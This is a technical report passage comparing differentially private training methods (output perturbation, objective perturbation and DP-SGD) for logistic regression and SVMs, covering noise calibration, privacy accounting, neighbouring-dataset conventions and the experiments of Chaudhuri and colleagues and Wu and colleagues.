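# Accuracy of Differentially Private Learning Methods at a Fixed Privacy Budget: DP-SGD, Loss Perturbation and Output Perturbation

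## The three methods and the meaning of a fixed privacy budget

Differential privacy is a mathematical condition on algorithms that process people's records. If an algorithm satisfies it, the distribution of its output hardly changes when one record changes, so an observer who sees the output can infer little about any one person. According to *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025), Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the condition in 2006 for statistical databases. In machine learning, the records are training examples and the output is a trained model. Ordinary training does not meet the condition, since a classifier can depend heavily on a few records near its decision boundary. Private training therefore adds random noise, which reduces accuracy.

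Differentially private training usually adds noise in one of three places. Output perturbation adds it to the finished weights. Objective perturbation, also called loss perturbation, adds a random term to the function that training minimises. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), also called gradient perturbation, adds noise to every gradient step. DP-SGD is by far the most common because it works for neural networks. Their losses are non-convex, so the usual privacy proofs for the other two methods don't apply. All three methods work for simple models such as logistic regression, but the evidence on their relative accuracy conflicts. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, cite some evaluations in which DP-SGD beat objective perturbation and another that found the opposite.

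### Privacy, sensitivity and the Gaussian mechanism

A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Neighbouring datasets differ in one record. Under the add/remove convention, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks, while under the replace-one convention, both datasets have the same size and one record has a different value. The same ε means different things under the two conventions, which matters when comparing papers.

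The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. At ε = 0.5 the factor e^ε is about 1.65, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts usually keep ε below one for simple database queries and accept values up to about ten in deep learning. The slack δ has to be much smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm could satisfy the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ, which would expose nδ records on average. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" differential privacy.

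Two properties make the definition practical. Any further computation on a private output leaves the privacy guarantee intact if it doesn't use the data again. Several private computations on the same data are also private when taken together, but with a larger ε and δ.

How much noise a computation needs depends on its sensitivity, the furthest its result can move between neighbouring datasets. The Gaussian mechanism takes a result with sensitivity S, measured as Euclidean distance, and adds independent normal noise to each coordinate. The classical formula for the standard deviation is

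σ = S · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

which is valid only for ε below one. There is also an exact relation, which holds for every ε. With μ = S/σ and Φ the normal distribution function, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ) precisely when δ is at least

Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The exact relation permits less noise at the same budget.

### The learning problem

Suppose each of n records consists of a vector x of d features, scaled so that its length is at most one, and a label y equal to +1 or −1. Logistic regression predicts the label from the sign of the score w·x, where w is a vector of d weights. Training chooses the weights that minimise

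J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖², with ℓ(w; x, y) = ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)).

The average is the empirical risk, and the last term is the regulariser, which penalises large weights. Minimising their sum is called regularised empirical risk minimisation. Logistic regression is a generalised linear model (GLM), meaning that its loss depends on the weights only through the inner product w·x.

The privacy analysis depends on three constants. The gradient bound L is the maximum length of one record's loss gradient, and the smoothness β is the maximum curvature of one record's loss. For logistic loss on features of length at most one, L = 1 and β = 1/4. The regularisation strength λ is a lower bound on the curvature of J in every direction, so J has exactly one minimiser.

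J averages the loss over records, but some papers, including the one by Redberg and colleagues, sum it. Summing multiplies the whole objective by n, so an averaged λ of 0.01 on 10,000 records becomes a summed λ of 100. Using a λ from one convention in a sensitivity formula written for the other gives a result that is wrong by a factor of n.

### Output perturbation

1. Find the exact minimiser ŵ of J.
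2. Compute the sensitivity S = 2L/(nλ), for replace-one neighbours.
3. Draw Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = S√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε for each of the d weights.
4. Release ŵ plus the noise.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009; journal version 2011) derives the sensitivity used in step 2. Replacing one record changes the gradient of J by at most 2L/n at any point. The old gradient was zero at the old minimiser, so the new gradient there has length at most 2L/n. Since J curves by at least λ in every direction, its gradient grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from the minimiser. The new minimiser therefore lies within 2L/(nλ) of the old one.

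The proof requires a convex, differentiable loss with a known gradient bound and a strongly convex regulariser. It does not use the smoothness β. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with pure differential privacy, and their noise vector has density proportional to exp(−nλε‖b‖/2) instead of a Gaussian density. Its average length, 2d/(nλε), grows in proportion to d, whereas the length of a Gaussian vector grows with √d.

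### Objective perturbation

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni proposed loss perturbation in 2008. *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, 2012) introduced the version with Gaussian noise. In the averaged notation, this version is defined as follows.

1. Check that λ ≥ 2β/(nε), and add regularisation if it is not.
2. Draw a random vector b whose d coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation σ = L√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε)/ε.
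3. Find the exact minimiser of J(w) + (b·w)/n.
4. Release the minimiser and keep b secret.

In loss perturbation, the formula for σ contains neither λ nor the sensitivity of the minimiser. The noise tilts the objective J, and how far the minimiser moves depends on the shape of J. It barely moves where the data make J steep-sided.

Privacy follows because, for a given dataset, each possible output w is the minimiser for exactly one b, the one that brings the gradient of the perturbed objective to zero at w. The same w therefore requires one value of b under D and another under D′. Under the add/remove convention these values differ by one record's gradient, whose length is at most L, and Gaussian noise of the stated size hides a difference that small. The mapping from noise to output also scales volumes by slightly different amounts under the two datasets, and the condition on λ in step 1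 limits that effect to half of ε.

These steps require stronger assumptions than output perturbation does. The loss must have a continuous second derivative, and each record may add curvature in only one direction, which holds for GLMs. Redberg and colleagues found that earlier proofs had overlooked a dependence between the noise vector and the minimiser. Without the GLM structure, the privacy bound depends on the dimension. The correspondence also fails if the optimiser stops short of the exact minimiser. A variant called Approximate Minima Perturbation fixes this by adding a little more noise.

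### DP-SGD

DP-SGD never needs a minimiser. Ponomareva and colleagues give the version that Abadi and colleagues introduced for deep learning in 2016:

1. Start from random weights. Fix a clipping bound C, a noise multiplier σ, a batch size B, a learning rate η and a number of steps T.
2. At each step, pick a random batch by including every record independently with probability q = B/n.
3. Compute the loss gradient of each record in the batch separately, and scale down any gradient longer than C to length C.
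4. Add the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divide by B.
5. Move the weights by −η times the result. After T steps, release the weights.

Clipping bounds the sensitivity, which the other methods bound through assumptions about the loss. Each record contributes at most C to the gradient sum, whatever the model, so the privacy proof does not depend on convexity or convergence. For logistic regression on features of length at most one, clipping at C = 1 changes nothing, because L is already 1.

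The usual privacy analysis of DP-SGD covers the whole sequence of noisy gradients, so it holds even if an attacker sees the model after every step. In most applications, only the final weights are released. Tighter analyses exist for this case, but they apply to convex, smooth problems. The analyses of output and loss perturbation cover a single release.

Worst-case theory does not rank the methods. For convex losses with bounded gradients, Ponomareva and colleagues report that variants of DP-SGD reach the optimal excess training loss, which is of order √d/(εn) up to logarithms. Kifer and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for Gaussian objective perturbation. Any difference in accuracy at a fixed budget must then come from constants, the data or tuning.

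### Privacy accounting

A run of DP-SGD applies the Gaussian mechanism to the same data hundreds or thousands of times. Privacy accounting calculates the total ε and δ of these steps. A looser calculation requires more noise for the same stated budget, which lowers accuracy without making the model any less private.

Basic composition adds up the ε's and the δ's. If each of T steps is (ε₀, δ₀)-private, the run is (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-private. Under strong composition, ε grows roughly with √T because the privacy losses of separate steps partly cancel, but δ is slightly larger.

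Sampling batches at random also improves privacy, because each record enters a step with only probability q. For small ε₀, the step's guarantee improves from (ε₀, δ₀) to about (qε₀, qδ₀). This effect, called privacy amplification by subsampling, weakens quickly as ε₀ grows, and Ponomareva and colleagues think a larger batch is usually the more efficient way to reach a small ε.

The privacy loss of an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probabilities under D and under D′. An (ε, δ) pair summarizes the distribution of this loss only crudely, so composing T pairs discards information at every step. The moments accountant of Abadi et al. (2016) instead bounds the moments of the privacy loss, adds those bounds across steps, and converts to (ε, δ) once at the end. Mironov (2017) restates this idea as a definition of privacy, called Rényi differential privacy.

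Numerical accountants compute the distribution of the total privacy loss itself. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with one million records, batches of 5,000, a noise multiplier of 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. After one pass over the data, the Rényi method gives ε = 1.2 and the numerical accountant gives 0.59. After 100 passes, the values are 4.95 and 4.62. Switching to a numerical accountant can therefore halve the reported ε for a short run, but it makes little difference for a long one.

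### The size of the noise in one example

Take logistic regression with n = 10,000, λ = 0.01, L = 1, ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁵ and replace-one neighbours.

For output perturbation, the sensitivity is 2/(10,000 × 0.01) = 0.02. The factor √(2 ln 125,000) is 4.84, so the classical formula gives a noise standard deviation of 0.02 × 4.84/0.5, or about 0.194 per weight. The noise vector across all d weights has a length of about 0.194 × √d, which is 0.87 for d = 20 and 13.7 for d = 5,000.

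The length of this noise can be compared with that of the trained weight vector ŵ. The objective equals ln 2 at w = 0 and is no higher at its minimum, so (λ/2)‖ŵ‖² ≤ ln 2 and ‖ŵ‖ is at most 11.8. With 5,000 features the noise is longer than any weight vector that training could have produced, though with 20 it may be a modest disturbance. Pure differential privacy at the same ε would give an average noise length of 0.04d, which is 0.8 for 20 features and 200 for 5,000.

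The length of the noise vector does not directly determine the number of errors. The noise in a record's score is the inner product of the noise vector and the record's features. Since the features have length at most one, this noise has a standard deviation of at most 0.19 for any d. Whether it flips a prediction depends on how far the score was from zero. The limit on the noise in each score is one reason GLMs can avoid some of the dependence on dimension found in general bounds.

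In noisy gradient descent on the full dataset for 100 steps, the averaged gradient has sensitivity 2L/n = 0.0002. Zero-concentrated differential privacy, a relative of the Rényi definition, is a convenient way to account for Gaussian steps. A Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity S has ρ = S²/(2σ²), the ρ values add across steps, and the total converts to ε through ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). Setting ε = 0.5 gives ρ = 0.0053 for the run, or 0.000053 per step, which requires noise of about 0.019 per coordinate at each step. The table gives the noise that the same 100 steps need under other accounting methods.

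| Accounting method | Noise per coordinate per step |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 0.23 |
| Strong composition | 0.12 |
| Zero-concentrated differential privacy | 0.019 |
| Exact Gaussian relation | 0.014 |

The algorithm, the data and the budget are the same in every row. An experimenter who used strong composition would add about eight times as much noise as the exact relation requires, and would find noisy gradient descent far less accurate than it can be. The exact relation also lowers the noise for output perturbation, but only from 0.19 to 0.14, because a single release involves no composition. Better accounting has therefore helped gradient methods most, and comparisons made before about 2016 may understate their accuracy.

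The figures 0.019 and 0.19 are not directly comparable, because the gradient noise is added 100 times and its accumulation depends on the curvature of the objective. With a learning rate of 1, each step multiplies the earlier noise in a given direction by one minus the curvature in that direction. After 100 steps, the accumulated noise is about 0.13 in a flat direction, where the data contribute no curvature and only λ acts, and about 0.04 where the data contribute a curvature of 0.1. Part of the noise reduction in the flat direction comes from stopping early. The weights there have by then covered only about 63% of the distance to the minimiser, so the lower noise comes with some bias.

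Curvature affects objective perturbation in a similar way. Kifer and colleagues' formula assumes add/remove neighbours. Converting it to replace-one by halving ε and shrinking δ gives a standard deviation of about 41 for each coordinate of b, or 0.0041 after division by n. To a first approximation, the minimiser moves by that amount divided by the total curvature. The shift is 0.41 where λ is the only source of curvature, which is larger than the noise in output perturbation. It falls to 0.037, about a fifth of that noise, where the data add a curvature of 0.1. Much of the disadvantage in flat directions comes from a loose bound, which Redberg and colleagues have since tightened considerably.

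For logistic loss on feature vectors of length at most one, the data's curvature sums to at most 1/4 over all d directions. With 20 features the average is at most 0.0125, about the same as λ. With 5,000 it is at most 0.00005, and λ is much larger than the data's curvature in nearly every direction. Objective perturbation and gradient descent can then benefit from that curvature only in the few directions where the data concentrate.

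### One ε, several budgets

Papers that report the same ε may still have different privacy budgets, most often because they define neighbouring datasets differently. Adding or removing a record changes a sum of clipped gradients by at most C. Replacing a record can change it by 2C, because the old and new gradients can both have length C and point in opposite directions. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) accordingly extends results for add/remove neighbours to replace-one neighbours by doubling the noise scale. Some papers, such as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), call replace-one "substitute" or "edit".

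Papers on the three methods use different conventions. Chaudhuri and colleagues used replace-one, while Kifer and colleagues and Redberg and colleagues used add/remove. In the example above, a gradient method would need noise of about 0.0097 per step under add/remove, compared with 0.019 under replace-one. Comparing the gradient method under add/remove with output perturbation under replace-one, both at a stated ε = 0.5, would give the gradient method a twofold advantage in noise that comes only from the difference in convention.

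An add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a weaker replace-one guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). For example, an ε of 0.5 becomes 1.0, and δ rises from 10⁻⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻⁵. If δ has to stay at 10⁻⁵, the exact Gaussian relation gives a replace-one ε of about 1.07.

The difference between the add/remove and replace-one guarantees shows up in attacks. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of datasets in which one record had been swapped for a specially built one, and measured how reliably an attacker could tell the two apart. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on 500 pictures, training 2,500 models for each estimate. At large sampling rates the measured leakage exceeded the add/remove ε, and with their strongest attack it closely followed the replace-one ε. But for a network trained from scratch, attacks that could only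 alter an input record stayed within the add/remove bound. Both guarantees are valid, but add/remove only protects the fact that a person is in the data. Someone whose presence is already known needs the replace-one figure to hide a label or an attribute. Most software libraries report add/remove.

That habit has technical reasons. Add/remove suits the mathematics of random batches, but it makes the dataset size n private, which is awkward when a formula divides by n. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) therefore favours a "zero-out" convention, in which a blank record replaces a real one and n stays fixed. Under zero-out, ε means essentially the same as under add/remove.

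Differences in δ matter less, because the noise depends on δ only through the square root of a logarithm. Moving from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in the example raises the classical noise by about a quarter. The smaller value is still safer for 10,000 records, since 10⁻⁵ is only a tenth of 1/n.

How an implementation forms its batches can matter much more. The standard accountants assume Poisson sampling, in which each record is sampled into each batch independently. In *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition*, Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) show that in some settings, including some realistic for DP-SGD, Poisson sampling gives ε of about 1 while drawing fixed-size batches without replacement gives more than 10. Many training pipelines instead shuffle the data and work through it in order. Ponomareva and colleagues say that reporting the Poisson figure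 for such runs is common but inaccurate.

Formulas for converting between privacy definitions need checking too. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal print ε = μ + √(2 log(1/δ)) as a shortcut for the Gaussian mechanism. In the example, this shortcut would give an ε of about 4.9 instead of 0.5, and its ε does not approach zero even with infinite noise. The exact relation, which they also print, is the one to use.

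A stated ε often covers only a single training run. Trying several learning rates or clipping bounds on the same records also uses privacy budget, so if the stated ε leaves out this search, the total privacy loss is higher than reported.

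## Output against objective perturbation (Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2011)

Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008) proposed objective perturbation for logistic regression only. In 2011 Chaudhuri and colleagues extended it to a wider class of convex losses, corrected an error in the 2008 argument, and ran the first systematic comparison with output perturbation on real data. They did not test gradient methods. Objective perturbation was more accurate in almost every comparison because of the curvature of the training objective.

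### Data, models and tuning

The comparison used two public datasets. Adult contains demographic records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Dropping records with missing values left 45,220 people. About a quarter earn that much, so a classifier that always answers "no" has an error rate of 25%, and only lower error rates are of interest. KDDCup99 contains about five million network connections, and the task is to identify denial-of-service attacks. Chaudhuri and colleagues used a random sample of 70,000 connections, for which always answering "no" gives an error rate of 19%.

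Chaudhuri and colleagues turned each categorical attribute into binary columns, rescaled every column to a maximum of 1, and then rescaled every row to a length of at most 1. This produced 105 features for Adult and 119 for KDDCup99. The row scaling matters for privacy because it gives the gradient bound L = 1. But the column maxima are computed from the records, and the stated ε does not account for this.

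Chaudhuri and colleagues trained logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that penalises records on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. The usual SVM loss has a kink, so they used the Huber loss, which replaces the kink with a short parabola. At the parabola width they chose, the Huber loss has a smoothness β of 1, compared with 1/4 for logistic loss.

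All runs satisfied pure differential privacy for replace-one neighbours. The main experiments fixed the training set size and varied ε up to 0.5. For each method, Chaudhuri and colleagues tried a grid of λ values, picked the one with the lowest test error at ε = 0.1, and used it for every other ε. The private error rates are averages over ten-fold cross-validation and 50 runs of the randomised training. The table gives the best results at ε = 0.1, with the chosen λ in brackets.

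| Data and model | Non-private | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 15.3% | 24.0% (10⁻²) | 21.6% (10⁻²·⁵) |
| Adult, Huber SVM | 15.2% | 23.8% (10⁻²) | 20.5% (10⁻²·⁵) |
| KDDCup99, logistic regression | 0.16% | 3.04% (10⁻²) | 1.13% (10⁻²·⁵) |
| KDDCup99, Huber SVM | 0.13% | 0.92% (10⁻²) | 0.64% (10⁻²) |

On Adult, output perturbation was only about one percentage point better than always answering "no". Objective perturbation closed between a third and a half of the gap to the non-private model. On KDDCup99 both methods were useful, and for the SVM at larger ε output perturbation was nearly as accurate as objective perturbation. Beyond ε = 0.25 the SVM errors sometimes rose slightly as the privacy budget grew, which Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute to the uneven split of the labels.

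Much of the gap between the methods comes from the regularisation strength λ. Without any noise, logistic regression on Adult has an error of 19.0% at λ = 10⁻²·⁵ and 23.2% at λ = 10⁻². Strong regularisation therefore added 7.9 percentage points to the error of output perturbation, while noise added only 0.7. For objective perturbation, regularisation added 3.6 points and noise added 2.7.

Output perturbation adds too much noise to work well with the weaker regularization, λ = 10⁻²·⁵. The noise vector there has an average length of about 16, while the trained weight vector can be no longer than 21, and the error was 31.6%. Raising λ to 10⁻² shortens the noise vector to about 5 but also flattens the classifier.

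Choosing λ by test error on private records uses privacy budget that the stated ε leaves out. Chaudhuri and colleagues pointed this out and proposed a private alternative:

1. Split the data into m + 1 equal parts, where m is the number of candidate λ values.
2. Train one private classifier per candidate, each on its own part.
3. Count the mistakes zᵢ that each classifier makes on the last part.
4. Release classifier i with probability proportional to exp(−εzᵢ/2).

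Each record enters only one part, so the whole procedure satisfies ε-differential privacy. The random choice in step 4 adds at most 2 ln(m/0.05)/ε validation mistakes with 95% probability. With five candidates and 25,000 validation records, that is at most 0.7 percentage points at ε = 0.05 and 3.7 points at ε = 0.01. The larger drawback is that each classifier learns from only a fraction of the records. Adult was too small for this procedure. On KDDCup99, Chaudhuri and colleagues gave each of five classifiers between 60,000 and 120,000 records, and objective perturbation beat output perturbation at both ε = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, for both losses and at every size.

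### How curvature absorbs the noise

Under pure differential privacy, the two methods draw noise from nearly the same distribution. Output perturbation draws a vector b with density proportional to exp(−ε‖b‖/2) and releases ŵ + b/(nλ), where ŵ is the exact minimiser of the objective J. Objective perturbation draws b from the same family, with a slightly smaller ε for reasons explained below, and minimises J(w) + (b·w)/n.

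At the new minimiser the gradient of J must equal −b/n. Close to ŵ, that gradient is approximately H(w − ŵ), where H is the curvature matrix of J at ŵ. Solving for w gives

w ≈ ŵ − H⁻¹b/n.

In a direction where J has curvature h, objective perturbation therefore moves the minimiser by b/(nh), while output perturbation moves it by b/(nλ). The curvature h is λ plus whatever the data contribute, so it is never below λ. Output perturbation is in effect calibrated to the worst case, h = λ, in every direction.

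Take a model with two weights, n = 100,000, ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.001. Let J have a curvature of 0.05 in one direction and 0.001 in the other, where the data add nothing. The average length of b is 40, so a typical draw might have a size of 28 in each direction, or 0.00028 after division by n. The displacements are then:

| Method | Curvature 0.05 | Curvature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Output perturbation | 0.28 | 0.28 |
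| Objective perturbation | 0.0056 | 0.28 |

Objective perturbation moves the weights one-fiftieth as far as output perturbation does in the curved direction, and equally far in the flat one. To second order, a displacement raises J by half the curvature times the square of the displacement. The total increase in J is about 0.002 for output perturbation and 0.00004 for objective perturbation, also a factor of 50.

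The equal displacement in the flat direction changes few predictions on records like those in the training data, because either the records have feature values near zero along that direction or the model already classifies them with great confidence. One record adds at most a quarter of its squared feature value to the logistic curvature. In a direction with a data curvature of 0.049, typical feature values must therefore be at least 0.44, and the noise shifts a typical score by about 0.12 under output perturbation and about 0.0025 under objective perturbation.

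Dwork, Gopalan and colleagues, in *An Analysis of the Chaudhuri and Monteleoni Algorithm*, described the same effect in terms of sensitivity. Output perturbation scales its noise to the global sensitivity, which is the worst case over all datasets. The local sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change the output for the dataset at hand, may be much smaller and may differ between directions. Scaling the noise directly to local sensitivity would leak information, because the noise level would depend on the records. In objective perturbation, the distribution of b is fixed in advance, and the minimisation adapts the effect of b on the output to the dataset.

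The advantage depends on the data adding curvature well above λ. On Adult, the average data curvature over 105 directions is at most 0.0024, which is below the chosen λ of 0.0032, so the gain must have come from a few directions where the records concentrate. The two methods behave alike where the data add little curvature. *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime* (2024) presents an exact theory for data with many features, which gives a more complicated ranking.

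### The price of objective perturbation

Part of the budget goes on hiding the curvature itself. Replacing one record changes the curvature of the summed loss in at most two directions, by at most β in each. Hiding that change uses up some of ε, so the noise may spend only

ε′ = ε − 2 ln(1 + β/(nλ)).

If ε′ is zero or negative, the algorithm raises the total regularisation to β/(n(e^(ε/4) − 1)) and sets ε′ = ε/2.

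This rule explains a spike in error in the 2011 results. For the Huber SVM on KDDCup99, objective perturbation had an error of 18.3% at λ = 10⁻³·⁵, but 1.9% at the next smaller λ in the grid and 1.2% at the next larger. With β = 1 and 63,000 training records per fold, ε′ at that λ is only 0.002, but still positive, so the fallback does not apply. The noise vector is therefore about 25 times as long as it would be under the fallback. Switching to the fallback at small positive values of ε′ would have avoided the spike.

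The loss must also have a second derivative. The Huber loss lacks one at two points, so Chaudhuri and colleagues needed a separate argument for it. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) singles out one requirement as crucial, that each record add curvature in only one direction.

Objective perturbation also needs the exact minimiser, and the 2011 experiments may not always have found it. On Adult, objective perturbation of logistic regression had an error of 82.5% at the three smallest λ values. Labelling everyone a high earner would give 75%, and pure noise about 50%. Chaudhuri, Sarwate and Monteleoni (2013) reported in *Documentation for Regularized LR and Regularized SVM code* that the optimiser had trouble converging for objective perturbation near λ = 10⁻⁴, which is a likely cause of the 82.5% error. None of these failures affects the best results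 in the table above. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) treats exact minimisation as impractical at large scale and uses Approximate Minima Perturbation instead.

Both methods assume bounded gradients, but the gradients of squared loss are unbounded unless the weights are limited. Cortild and Cartis (2026), in *Quadratic Objective Perturbation*, replace most of the linear noise with a random quadratic term, so that the noise itself supplies curvature. Their proof requires the gradients of different records to be close together only at one public reference point, but it still requires a smooth convex loss and ε below one. In their experiments, the excess loss of linear objective perturbation grew with the size of the region allowed for the weights, while that of the quadratic version stayed stable. Logistic regression on scaled features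 already has bounded gradients, so it does not need this change.

### The Gaussian version of 2012

The pure-privacy noise grows in proportion to the number of features d. Kifer and colleagues replaced it with Gaussian noise in 2012, which requires allowing a small δ. Their method also requires λ ≥ 2β/(nε), a mild condition. For logistic regression on Adult at ε = 0.1, this means λ ≥ 0.00012, far below the values that gave the best accuracy, so the condition would not have reduced accuracy.

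Kifer and colleagues note that when δ is below 1/n², the relaxed guarantee means nearly the same as the pure one. For Adult, δ = 10⁻¹⁰ meets this condition. With Adult's 105 features, the Gaussian vector b then has a typical length of about 1,400, compared with 2,100 for the pure-privacy noise in their algorithm. With 5,000 features, the Gaussian length would be about 9,800 and the pure-privacy length about 100,000. Below about 48 features the pure-privacy noise is shorter, so the Gaussian version helps mainly on data with many features. Redberg and colleagues have since tightened the privacy analysis of the Gaussian version.

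The 2012 proof also covers hard limits on the weights and regularisers that are not differentiable everywhere, neither of which the 2011 proof allowed. This extended the method to the lasso, which penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, and to linear regression with bounded weights.

Kifer and colleagues remarked that output and objective perturbation were about equally accurate in worst-case theory, although objective perturbation did much better in experiments. This somewhat understates the theoretical advantage of objective perturbation. The 2011 bounds on the number of records needed grow in the same way with d and 1/ε, but for logistic regression the bound for output perturbation has an extra term. It is larger by a factor of ‖w₀‖/√γ, where w₀ is the classifier to be matched and γ is the excess loss allowed, so the gap widens on difficult problems.

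Kifer and colleagues credited Dwork and colleagues with an analysis that explains the experiments, and extended it beyond logistic regression. They assumed that J has curvature of at least h in every direction near its minimum, and showed that the noise then moves the minimiser by at most 2‖b‖/(nh). The worst-case bound has λ in place of h. For linear regression with many more records than features, Gaussian noise lowered their bound on the excess loss from order d³/n to d^(5/2)/n, and the curvature assumption lowered it again to d²/n, ignoring logarithms and the privacy parameters. Because h is the smallest curvature over all directions, the bound does not improve when the data curve the objective steeply in only a few of them.

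## Output perturbation against early private SGD (Wu and colleagues, 2017)

Output and objective perturbation, as Chaudhuri and colleagues defined them, need the exact minimiser of the training objective, but on a large dataset an optimiser usually stops before reaching it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Bolt-on Differential Privacy for Scalable Stochastic Gradient Descent-based Analytics*, removed this requirement for output perturbation by bounding how far one record can move the weights that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces, whether or not it has converged. They reported up to four times the test accuracy of two earlier algorithms that add noise at every step. Much of that margin arose because one baseline received far more noise than its privacy guarantee needed, and the output perturbation runs with regularisation received too little.

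The algorithm is ordinary SGD with one extra line at the end:

1. Shuffle the m training records once.
2. Run SGD for k passes over the records in that order.
3. Add noise to the final weights, scaled to their sensitivity, and release the result.

### How far one record can move the final weights

Suppose two runs of SGD start from the same weights, on datasets that differ in the value of one record. The shuffle does not depend on the records' contents, so it is enough to compare runs that use the same order. The distance between their weights starts at zero and changes as follows.

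1. At most steps, both runs use the same record. If the loss is convex with smoothness β, its curvature h in any direction lies between 0 and β. A step of size η multiplies the gap between the runs in that direction by 1 − ηh. For η ≤ 2/β this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap cannot grow.
2. At the step that uses the changed record, the two runs follow different gradients. Each gradient has length at most L, so each run moves by at most ηL, and the gap grows by at most 2ηL.
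3. The changed record comes up once per pass. After k passes the gap is therefore at most 2kLη.

A γ-strongly convex loss has curvature of at least γ in every direction, so the shared steps pull the two runs together. Wu and colleagues used a step size of 1/(γt) at step t, capped at 1/β, so each shared step multiplies the gap between the runs by 1 − 1/t. When the changed record comes up at step t, it adds 2L/(γt) to the gap. The later steps multiply that amount by t/T, where T = km is the total number of steps, leaving 2L/(γkm) regardless of t. Adding up the record's k appearances gives a total gap of 2L/(γm).

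The exact minimiser has the same sensitivity. SGD therefore needs no extra noise whether it stops early or runs for longer, so the number of passes need not be fixed in advance.

The table gives the bounds for m = 50,000, L = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.001.

| Loss and step size | Sensitivity bound | 1 pass | 10 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, η = 1/√m | 2kLη | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.89 |
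| Convex, η = 2/(β(t + √m)) | (4L/β)(1/√m + ln k/m) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Strongly convex, η = min(1/β, 1/(γt)) | 2L/(γm) | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With a constant step size, the convex bound is smaller for up to four passes, and the strongly convex bound is smaller after that. The shrinking step size in the second row makes the bound nearly independent of k, but by the start of the second pass the steps have shrunk to about 1/220 of their initial size, so later passes can move the weights much less than the first.

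### Batches and a missing factor

In practice SGD averages the gradients of b records at each step. The changed record then adds 2ηL/b to the gap each time it appears, and the convex bound falls to 2kLη/b. Wu and colleagues also divided the strongly convex bound by b, which is wrong because larger batches mean fewer steps and hence fewer contractions. With T = km/b steps, each appearance of the record contributes (2L/b)/(γT) = 2L/(γkm) to the final gap, so b cancels and the k appearances still add up to 2L/(γm).

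*Rényi Differentially Private ERM for Smooth Objectives* (Chen, Lee and Kifer, 2019) gives a bound for constant step sizes that shows the same cancellation. In this report's notation, the bound is 2ηL/(b(1 − (1 − ηγ)^(m/b))), which for small steps is close to 2L/(γm) at any batch size.

The experiments used batches of 50. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images with 60,000 training records, the divided bound is 0.013 at γ = 0.0001. This includes an unnecessary factor of two for the regulariser's gradient, which is the same function in both runs. Flipping the label of a record of length one whose features overlap with no other record's changes the final weights by about 0.11 after ten passes, more than eight times the bound. The true ε of those runs was therefore at least eight times the stated one. For the ten-digit classifier at a stated ε of 1, the correct noise vector would have had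 an average length of about 167, while the trained weights can be no longer than 118.

The convex runs do not have this problem.

### The database experiments

Wu and colleagues studied machine learning inside a database. They had spoken to developers at several database companies and found that none of the major tools offered private SGD, partly because it was inaccurate and partly because it needed invasive code changes. They built all the algorithms into Bismarck, which runs SGD inside the PostgreSQL database.

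Output perturbation took about ten lines of Python to implement. The two baselines needed dozens of lines of C because they add noise after every batch. At 20 passes with batches of 10, the baselines ran two to three times slower than output perturbation, which was almost as fast as ordinary SGD. At a batch size of 1 the baselines were up to six times slower, and at 500 the difference practically disappeared.

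The accuracy tests used three main datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Training records | Features | ε tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 60,000 | 784, projected to 50 | 0.1 to 4 |
| Protein | Two classes | 72,876 | 74 | 0.01 to 0.4 |
| Forest Covertype | Two classes | 498,010 | 54 | 0.01 to 0.4 |

A random projection reduced the number of features in MNIST, which shortened the noise vector required for pure differential privacy. Without noise, the projection lowered accuracy only slightly. MNIST also needed ten classifiers, one per digit, each with a tenth of the privacy budget.

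Wu and colleagues trained logistic regression and a Huber SVM, with and without regularisation, under both pure and (ε, δ) privacy with δ = 1/m². In one set of tests they assumed that hyperparameters could be tuned on public data, and used ten passes with λ = 0.0001. In the other they tuned privately with Chaudhuri and colleagues' procedure, choosing between 5 and 10 passes and among three values of λ. When they tested all six combinations, each candidate model was trained on only a seventh of the records.

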